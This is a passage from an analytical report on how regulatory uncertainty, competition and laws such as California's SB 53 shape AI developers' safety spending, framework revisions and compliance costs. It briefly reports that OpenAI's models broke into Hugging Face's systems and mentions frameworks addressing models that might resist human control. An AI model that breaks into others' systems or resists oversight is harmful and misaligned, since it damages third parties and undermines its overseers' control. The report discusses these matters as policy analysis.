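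The prediction that racing developers will postpone safety work depends mainly on two assumptions, that winning is enormously valuable and that resources spent on safety are not available for speed. Weight security fits the second assumption fairly well. Alignment research fits it less well, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. Models of these races also differ in what they predict when the danger is great. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can go on racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Other models cannot show how a rule would change safety budgets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, takes the pace of safety learning as given in its main version, so no rule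 could affect it.

Suppose a law requires every developer to reserve a fifth of its computing power for safety, but a court may strike it down in a year. A developer that complies early slows its capability research while its rivals wait. If the court then strikes down the law, the developer can reverse almost everything else by moving its chips back within days, but it can't recover the time it lost in the race. Its accounts wouldn't include that loss, so it has more reason to wait than they would suggest.

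Although competition usually weakens the case for waiting, it makes postponing safety work more attractive, because developers can use the resources they save to move faster. A law that all developers expected to last would reduce this pressure, since each could slow down without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation of the whole industry.

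The three models support different ratings in the table. Customer demand gives developers a reason to keep working on everyday reliability, but a race puts pressure on them to postpone any safety work that slows them down. Weight security is unusual because a race also makes it more valuable. A rival that steals the weights saves the time their owner spent building them.

### How much do developers spend on safety?

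Company figures are too sparse to test these predictions. The clearest figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). "AI-driven" research and development used about 12%. These figures leave most of the computing power unexplained and do not divide it into safety and capability work.

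Anthropic also cautioned that the 6% does not show its total effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team of fifty people studying why a model lies might use fewer chips than one large training run, and their salaries would not appear in the figure. The company chose to report computing power partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). However, computing power is a poor measure for comparing a security team with a research programme.

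Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the July week was typical, 6% of that, or just under $600 million, is a rough upper limit on the quarter's computing bill for safety research. The actual bill would be well below that limit, because the 6% applies only to research and development, while the total includes the computing power that serves customers.

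OpenAI says the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5% to the total, and if it covered a twentieth, it would add only 1%. The 20% figure therefore does not mean that OpenAI spends three times as large a share on safety as Anthropic.

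The company also stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like this may be one of the biggest sacrifices a developer makes for safety, but it would not appear in a safety budget because the developer mostly loses time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for these measures. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and there were early signs that an unreleased model might have reached OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The response covered security, monitoring and alignment research, which are all useful to a developer even if no rule requires them. In the waiting formula, the incident increased the loss from delay. OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure regulators, so the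 case does not show what it would have done with no prospect of regulation.

Even a full set of accounts would be hard to compare across companies, because much safety work also improves the product. Suppose a developer spends 6% of its research budget on work that serves only safety and another 10% on training that makes its models both more reliable and more useful. It could honestly report 6% or 16%. Companies also have reasons to choose different figures for different audiences, because investors may worry about safety costs that a regulator may want to see. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's filing for its share sale plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

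Counting publications is no better, since developers publish much of their safety research but keep most of their work on frontier capabilities secret. Anthropic's 6% covers a single week, with no matching figure for 2025, so it cannot show whether the company's safety work grew or shrank after Trump revoked Biden's order. A longer series would still need to separate the types of work, because a developer could respond to a repeal by dropping its reporting system and spending the money on securing its model weights, which would leave its total safety spending unchanged.

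## Have AI developers avoided durable safety commitments because rules may change?

Developers publish few figures about safety spending, but they do publish dated versions of their safety commitments. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) therefore show what each company promised, when it changed those promises and how it explained the changes. All three companies kept the right to revise their frameworks, and by April 2025 all three frameworks allowed them to do less if competitors did less. The companies may have made such flexible promises because they feared that rules would change, or because they feared competitors, which is the reason they usually give.

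### Two predictions

The hypothesis is that a developer that expects rules to be reversed will prefer safety commitments that are conditional, revisable or easy to abandon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 40 in trust from customers and recruits by promising to hold back risky models. It loses 10 by keeping the promise if a law makes rivals do the same, but 100 if the law is overturned and it has to hold back alone. An escape clause would let the developer drop the promise without loss once the law was overturned, but people would trust the weaker promise less, so the developer would gain only 20.

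| Chance the law survives | Value of a firm promise | Value of a promise with an escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 11 |
| 50% | −15 | 15 |
| 10% | −51 | 19 |

The developer makes the firm promise only if it thinks the law has more than an 80% chance of surviving. It prefers the escape clause even when it is almost sure the law won't survive, so a developer that includes one may confidently expect lenient rules rather than be uncertain about them.

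The rival theory is that a threat of stricter rules prompts companies to act voluntarily. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) present a model in which citizens must spend time and money to lobby for a law. Companies can prevent this lobbying by cleaning up just enough that the law is no longer worth the effort. As evidence, the paper shows that American companies cut releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had more members. It treats larger membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

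If AI developers behave the same way, their promises should become more common when a strict law looks likely and less common when the threat recedes. They should also prefer to make promises jointly, because one developer's restraint would help protect the whole industry from a law, and each would rather leave that restraint to its rivals.

The two theories are compatible. The threat of a law gives a developer a reason to make promises, and doubt about how long the law would last gives it a reason to keep them easy to change, so a developer facing both would make many flexible promises.

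### What the three frameworks allow

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies said from the start that they expected to revise these documents.

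| Date | Framework | Main change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | More flexible ways to judge whether a model is dangerous | A year's experience with the first version |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Recommended security levels for each danger threshold | Further research and talks with outside experts |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Two danger levels instead of four | Models improving faster, and a need for clearer priorities |
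| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | New thresholds, and more attention to models that might resist human control | New research on these risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the whole industry should do | Unclear tests, politics and competition |

The clauses about competitors most closely match the conditional promises in the hypothesis. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

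Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI attached more conditions than Google did. It would first have to confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

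Each of these clauses depends on what another developer does, and a change in the law does not trigger any of them. That counts somewhat against regulatory uncertainty as the explanation, but not decisively. A law that bound every developer would also stop rivals from releasing unprotected models, so a developer that expected such a law to last would have less need of the clause.

The timing is also inconclusive. Google's and OpenAI's clauses appeared within three months of Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out that same month and made competition look much fiercer. Anthropic's clause appeared before both events, in October 2024. Biden's order was still in force then, but the presidential election was only weeks away and Trump had promised to repeal the order.

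Some revisions had no obvious connection with either law or competition. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. A company may revise a commitment because it discovers how hard the commitment is to meet only when it is about to take effect.

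### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The February 2026 revision is the best test of the hypothesis, because Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise and explained why at length. The earlier policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has one list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

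An appendix adds promises to follow those recommendations where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Anthropic previously owed the strong safeguards unless a rival behaved badly, but now owes them only if rivals behave well. In terms of the numerical example, it has replaced a firm promise with one that depends on what competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement, one of them technical. The company had expected its danger thresholds to be clear, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't confidently say they are safe, even though the results don't prove they are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

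Another reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's remaining reason was what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that by the time its models became really dangerous, governments would be ready to require safeguards from all developers. But governments moved slowly, and the US government shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

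This is the strongest evidence in the frameworks that expectations about regulation affect promises, but it concerns missing regulation more than unpredictable regulation. Anthropic complained that strict federal rules were not coming, not that it couldn't tell which rules would apply. Its 2023 promise had served partly as a stopgap until a future law, and without the law it would have become a permanent burden that rivals did not share. A developer that has once wrongly counted on a law might reasonably avoid promises that depend on future legislation, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts. But the theory of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explains the change equally well, since a company has less reason to restrain itself when nobody is threatening to regulate it.

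Anthropic's managers put more weight on competition when they spoke to the press. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues similarly in the policy that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

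Outside commentators disagreed about whether a soft promise is worse than a firm one that the company may break. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sees the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside the company, considers the earlier use of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI narrowly favours honesty about what a company can do, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

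Non-binding goals can still lead to safety work. Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it says are not hard commitments but that it will grade itself on in public. In February 2026 it set a goal, with only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, almost three months before its target date. A cautious company would have been unlikely to make a binding promise to solve a research problem by a fixed date, so making the goal non-binding may have allowed it to be more ambitious. But this is one success, graded by the company itself, and it doesn't show that Anthropic would also meet a goal that conflicted with a product launch.

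The new policy has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review.

### What happens when a promise becomes legally binding

Until 2026, no AI-specific law required American developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for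 each violation.

SB 53 requires each developer to write its own safety standard, which the state then enforces. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. A developer must promise something, but each specific promise it adds increases its legal risk.

Suppose a developer plans ten safety measures for the year and is 95% sure of completing each one. If it promises all ten and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 60% chance of keeping every promise. If it promises only three and works on the other seven without mentioning them, that chance rises to 86%. The models may be equally safe in both cases, but the shorter list of promises looks much weaker and gives outsiders less to check.

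The fines alone would not deter anyone. In the ten-promise case, the developer expects to break half a promise a year, which would cost it at most $500,000. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a $1 million fine is about eight minutes of its revenue. A finding that it had broken its own safety rules would do it far more harm by damaging customers' trust, and the investigation might turn up material for other lawsuits. California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 showed that the state's attorney general is willing to take a frontier developer to court over its safeguards.

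Doubt about whether SB 53 will last should make developers a little bolder in what they promise. If Congress may preempt the law next year, promising too much carries less legal risk, because the state may never get to enforce the promise. The expected penalty for a broken promise is the chance of breaking it, multiplied by the penalty and by the chance that the law survives long enough to be enforced.

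SB 53 also makes it harder for companies to abandon a promise quietly. This makes their frameworks somewhat more durable, but it also encourages them to promise less. The effect on safety depends on which promises they leave out. Safety might suffer if they omit a specific commitment to hold back a model, but not if they omit a vague ambition that nobody would have kept.

Anthropic has responded by meeting California's requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that other documents will cover legal duties that differ from the policy or go beyond it, because it wants the policy to focus on the worst risks and not on every obligation it has. The separation also makes a court less likely to treat the more ambitious policy as the document the law requires Anthropic to obey, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply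 to the policy. Any tendency to promise less should appear in the compliance framework, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and there are too few versions of the framework to show one.

### How uncertain enforcement penalises openness

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) setting out its plans to sell shares to the public. An S-1 is the document in which an American company tells investors about its risks. Anthropic warned that its positions on regulation and safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It also said that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face, and could continue to do so.

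According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, the filing warns that such a backlash might lead officials to investigate the company, enforce rules against it but not against similar rivals, or treat it worse in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff.

A simple calculation shows why uneven enforcement discourages openness. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its safeguards and can either publish it or stay silent. An investigation would cost the company *F*. The chance of one is *a* if it publishes and *b* if it does not. Publishing brings a benefit *B*, such as trust or help from outside researchers. The developer gains from publishing only if

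*B* > (*a* − *b*) × *F*

If an investigation costs a developer $200 million and publishing raises the chance of one from 5% to 15%, publishing costs $20 million on average. If the regulator instead investigates developers at random, each with a 15% chance regardless of what it has published, publishing no longer adds any expected cost, even though developers that publish nothing are three times as likely to be investigated as before. The expected cost of publishing depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so regulators can enforce a rule more strictly while discouraging openness less.

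The difference is likely to be large when officials have few inspectors and no settled test of what counts as a violation, because a company's own admission is then the easiest evidence to find. Settled rules would help because a developer could tell in advance whether publishing a flaw would put it in breach. Compulsory disclosure also helps, since a rival can no longer avoid attention by publishing nothing. SB 53 compels disclosure of frameworks, and the Illinois audits should do the same for some of the evidence behind them. A developer that publishes more than the law requires would still stand out.

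Anthropic has reason to think that officials might single it out. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory, but that a divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In June the government had also imposed an export control on the company, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. The S-1 lists the possible return of such controls as a risk.

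These events concern a refusal to supply certain military uses, so they show that a safety position can hurt a developer, but not that disclosing a safety flaw can. The S-1 is also limited evidence. Lawyers list every plausible risk in such filings so that shareholders can't later complain they weren't warned, and a listed risk may be remote. Anthropic's statement that regulators have already used its disclosures is stronger evidence than a warning about what might happen.

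Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy, and its own framework requires a risk report every three to six months. The filing describes an incentive to disclose less, but nobody has yet shown that Anthropic acted on it. Changes in how much the company redacts from successive risk reports would be better evidence of whether it has.

### New commitments in an uncertain year

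AI developers made safety commitments in 2026 despite uncertainty about the rules. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord also encouraged developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised earlier in September that his company would admit such evaluators, and they have since begun work.

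The accord is only a partial counterexample, because even a developer worried about reversals would accept its terms. It is voluntary, a company can cancel an audit contract, and large developers already had safety staff. The companies also agreed to hire auditors before the standards for their internal controls existed, which would be rash if the promise were hard to get out of but is understandable if they can renegotiate or withdraw.

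Signing together also dealt with the problem Anthropic had described in February, since each company could accept the burden knowing that its main American rivals had agreed to the same terms. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory also predicts joint promises, and a voluntary scheme might weaken the case for a binding law. The accord fits competition and pre-emptive self-regulation better than the idea that uncertainty stops developers from committing.

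Anthropic's training delay is harder to dismiss. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

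Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training and would delay it further if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later ones. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up. No law required these steps. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when one might expect a new public company to avoid bad news about its products.

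The sacrifice may be smaller than it sounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, in Lifland's model it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and was presenting a natural gap as a pause. Outsiders cannot rule this out, though embedded evaluators might be able to.

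Even taken at face value, the delay is not a long-term commitment. Anthropic cannot recover the six weeks, but it has not bound itself to delay the model after this one, and it calls the 14-day wait an experiment. The delay made time for work on weight security and alignment, which a developer has the most reason to do whatever happens to the law. The case shows that a developer will accept a real delay for safety while the rules are unsettled, but not whether it would bind itself to keep doing so.

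### Which explanation fits best?

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the loosened promises. Each escape clause depends on what competitors do, and Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for its 2026 revision. But companies' stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because a developer would rather blame careless rivals than admit that it no longer fears regulation. Competition also does little to explain why Anthropic delayed its training alone, a month after a filing that Mowshowitz took to mean the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

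New technical evidence better explains why some developers became more careful. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and gave this as a reason to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training after its own models carried out a break-in. But technical evidence can also lead developers to weaken their promises, as Anthropic did after finding that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

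Political pressure seems a weaker explanation for the changes to the frameworks. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in the same month that it refused to give up its limits on military use, even though the government was attacking the limits, not the promise. If fear of the government had led Anthropic to drop commitments, one would expect it to have dropped the limits and kept the promise. This evidence covers only one company in one month, and political pressure may have influenced less visible decisions.

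Regulatory uncertainty may explain some of the weakness in developers' safety commitments, but it should have most affected different commitments from the ones loosened in 2026. A developer unsure about future law has most reason to keep its options open on work that depends on legal wording, such as reporting and outside review. Anthropic instead added regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review, while loosening its commitment to have strong enough safeguards in place before going further with development. Those safeguards include security that would be valuable under any law. Reports cost less than stopping development, so cost and competition explain this pattern more easily than doubt about the rules.

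A lasting lenient law would distinguish between the explanations much better than a lasting strict one. Suppose Congress passed a light federal law that preempted the state laws, with enough support from both parties that developers expected it to last. If uncertainty had made their promises weak, the remaining ones should become firmer, even if there were fewer of them, because developers would no longer need to hedge. If they had made promises to head off stricter rules, the promises should weaken once that threat was gone. If competition was the main cause, little should change until rivals changed their behaviour. If technical evidence was driving the revisions, further revisions should follow new test results, mostly in the risk area tested. Under a strict law that everyone expected to last, developers would probably make firmer promises under all of these explanations except the technical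 one.

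## Do frequent rule changes favour large AI developers?

When a rule changes, a developer's lawyers have to interpret the new text and its engineers have to adjust its testing and reporting systems. Much of this work costs about the same regardless of company size, so frequent changes should burden small firms most. Evidence from other industries partly supports this prediction. But the prediction fits companies that build products on AI models better than companies that train the most capable models, because American laws on frontier AI exempt smaller developers from most requirements.

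### The cost of compliance churn

Suppose that each rule change costs a developer $5 million, regardless of the developer's size, and that the rules change twice a year. Compliance would then cost $10 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. With these invented figures, each additional rule change per year would cost the larger firm another 0.05% of its revenue and the smaller firm another 10%.

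| How often the rule changes | Firm earning $50 million | Firm earning $500 million | Firm earning $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 2% of revenue a year | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Once a year | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Twice a year | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |

A small firm may therefore prefer an expensive rule that lasts to a cheaper one that keeps changing. A rule that cost $10 million to adopt and lasted five years would take 4% of the smallest firm's revenue a year, while a $5 million rule that changed annually would take 10%.

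Large firms have more products to adapt, but the cost can be a smaller share of their revenue. If each change cost $5 million plus $1 million per product, two changes a year would cost a firm with 40 products and $10 billion in revenue $90 million, or 0.9% of its revenue. A firm with one product and $50 million in revenue would spend $12 million, or 24%. Small firms can save some money by copying larger rivals. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, so a smaller developer can start from one of those instead of paying lawyers to draft its own.

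Size also helps a firm cope with uncertainty before any rule changes. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months cannot wait two years for a court ruling, but a large company can, or it can build two compliance systems and discard the one it doesn't need. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that larger firms are better placed to absorb costs, delay investment or adapt with the help of their own lawyers.

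Large firms can also try to influence the next rule change. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) reports that Facebook doubled its European lobbying budget in 2017 as the EU's new data protection law approached, and that it hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law. Google, Facebook and Apple each spend more than €3.5 million a year on lobbying in the EU. That sum is trivial for them but would be 7% or 8% of revenue for a firm earning $50 million. Small firms usually have to pool their money in a trade association instead.

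### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited how companies use the personal data of people in the EU since May 2018. Writers who argue that regulation hurts small firms often cite the fall in profits reported in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) that covers 61 countries. The paper measures exposure to the law by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU, and compares the profits of more and less exposed firms before and after the law took effect. On average, exposed firms' sales fell by 2% and their profits by 8%. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones such as Google and Microsoft had no significant loss.

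Two of the three economists, Frey and Presidente, later published a revised version with much weaker results. They left out companies based in the EU, counted only sales to consumers, and controlled for changes in European demand. Across all industries in the new 31-country sample, they found no significant effect on profits. Profits fell by 2.1% at the more exposed technology firms, but their sales did not fall. The earlier 8% figure probably included the effects of other problems in the European economy, but Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen still cited it in April 2026.

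The evidence that small firms suffered more also became weaker. When Frey and Presidente measured size by employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points larger at small firms. When they used total assets, only small firms had a clear loss, and when they used sales, size made no difference. Their data contain too few small firms to settle the question, and the two do not claim that the law caused the losses.

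These studies measure the burden of a new rule more than the effect of changing rules. The EU passed the GDPR in 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare, which is close to the opposite of frequent rule changes. Still, firms' one-off expenses rose while their ordinary operating costs did not, and the fall in profits was no longer detectable from 2019. Firms seem to have paid mainly to adapt, so a law that changed every year might have kept them paying. The recovery in profits is less certain because the 2019 sample is only about half the size of the samples for earlier years.

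Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) come closer to measuring uncertainty in *Privacy & market concentration*. They followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside vendors of advertising, video hosting and other services. These vendors often handle visitors' personal data, so each one adds legal risk. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites used 15% fewer vendors and were more likely to keep the largest ones. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

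Johnson and colleagues think websites in 2018 were probably unsure how, and how much, they needed to comply, because regulators had not yet fined anyone in this industry. They suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or better compliance. A hospital unsure what a future AI law will require might choose a famous developer for the same reasons. If cautious customers chose this way, uncertainty would favour large developers even if the law cost every developer the same share of revenue.

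Overall concentration returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Advertising was the exception, with concentration rising by 25% at first and still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year. Regulators had criticised advertising vendors more than any others, so the lasting change happened where the threat of enforcement was greatest.

### When small firms wanted the rule reversed

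In the American oil and gas industry, small firms pressed for the reversal of a rule on methane leaks, and several of the largest firms opposed it. The Obama administration had required companies to control leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. The Trump administration proposed loosening the requirements in August 2019 and did so a year later.

Global oil companies generally distanced themselves from Trump's proposal to roll back methane rules, while smaller American producers, who were struggling to make a profit when oil and gas prices were low, supported it (JPT, *Trump's Methane Rule Rollback Divides Oil and Gas Industry*). Independent producers called the change important to their survival (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why some oil companies oppose Trump's methane check rollback*). The head of the EPA defended it by saying that the old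 rules "fell heavily on small and medium-sized energy businesses" (E&E News, *Trump's methane rule rollback fractures oil industry*).

Fixed compliance costs would explain this split. A leak inspection probably costs about as much at a low-producing well as at a high-producing one, and The Hill's *Major oil companies oppose EPA methane rollback* notes that the new rules exempted small wells from some monitoring. Some of the companies that opposed the rollback already did more than the old rule required, so the rollback would have saved them little. They also worried that leaks would damage natural gas's reputation as a clean fuel. A rule that covers everyone also costs smaller rivals more relative to their size, which may or may not have influenced the companies that opposed the rollback.

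The companies did not divide neatly by size. The Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, reports in *ExxonMobil and Shell lead an industry divide on Trump climate rollback* that Exxon wanted the EPA to keep regulating methane but also backed a trade group's request for looser leak-detection rules, while Shell asked the agency to keep twice-yearly inspections. It also reports that Pioneer Natural Resources, an independent Texas producer, opposed deregulation.

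Size did not decide the outcome either. The EPA sided with the smaller firms, which Time took as a sign of those firms' influence in the Trump administration. A large lobbying budget helps less when the government is more sympathetic to the other side.

The case also shows that a reversal can help small firms if it loosens the rules, but the benefit depends on how long the looser rules last. Scientific American (2020) pointed out that a Democratic Congress could cancel the rollback, which it did in June 2021. In an invented example, a small producer saves $2 million a year by dropping its inspection programme and has to pay $5 million to rebuild it once the rule returns. It gains only if the rollback lasts more than two and a half years, and the actual rollback lasted less than one. The producer could keep its inspectors as a precaution, but then the rollback would save it almost nothing.

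### How the frontier laws treat smaller developers

The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) applies the argument about fixed costs to AI. In its example, a three-person team building software to screen job applicants has, in many places, the same basic duties as a company with a thousand employees. The laws in this example cover how companies use AI in decisions such as hiring, and they work differently from the laws on frontier models.

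California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table shows the main duties in Illinois, based on the summary in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

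| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has no model above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Has such a model, but revenue of $500 million or less | A transparency report before each release, and reports of serious incidents |
| Has such a model, and revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework, quarterly summaries of risk assessments and an annual independent audit |

Legislators wrote the revenue test to protect smaller firms. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law set it at $500 million. In the compliance churn example, a firm just above that threshold would lose 2% of its revenue to two rule changes a year, while the firm that would lose 20% is exempt from the most expensive duties.

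Because the three laws are so similar, they have also changed the rules less than their number suggests. Dunne thinks the states coordinated them intentionally (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The laws still differ in places, such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states.

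The laws may also need fewer revisions, because developers write their own standards. When testing methods improve, a developer can update its framework without the legislature changing the law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

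### Exemptions can change too

A small developer may be exempt today without knowing how long the exemption will last. Only a handful of models currently exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, as cited in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Some of those models will come from developers with modest revenue, which will then have to file transparency and incident reports.

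Legislators have already changed the definitions. New York's law initially covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and applied only above a minimum computing cost of $100 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the state removed both provisions in March 2026, nine months before the law takes effect. The National Law Review notes that California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year and may recommend updates. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies California's law should cover among the choices the state faces in implementing it.

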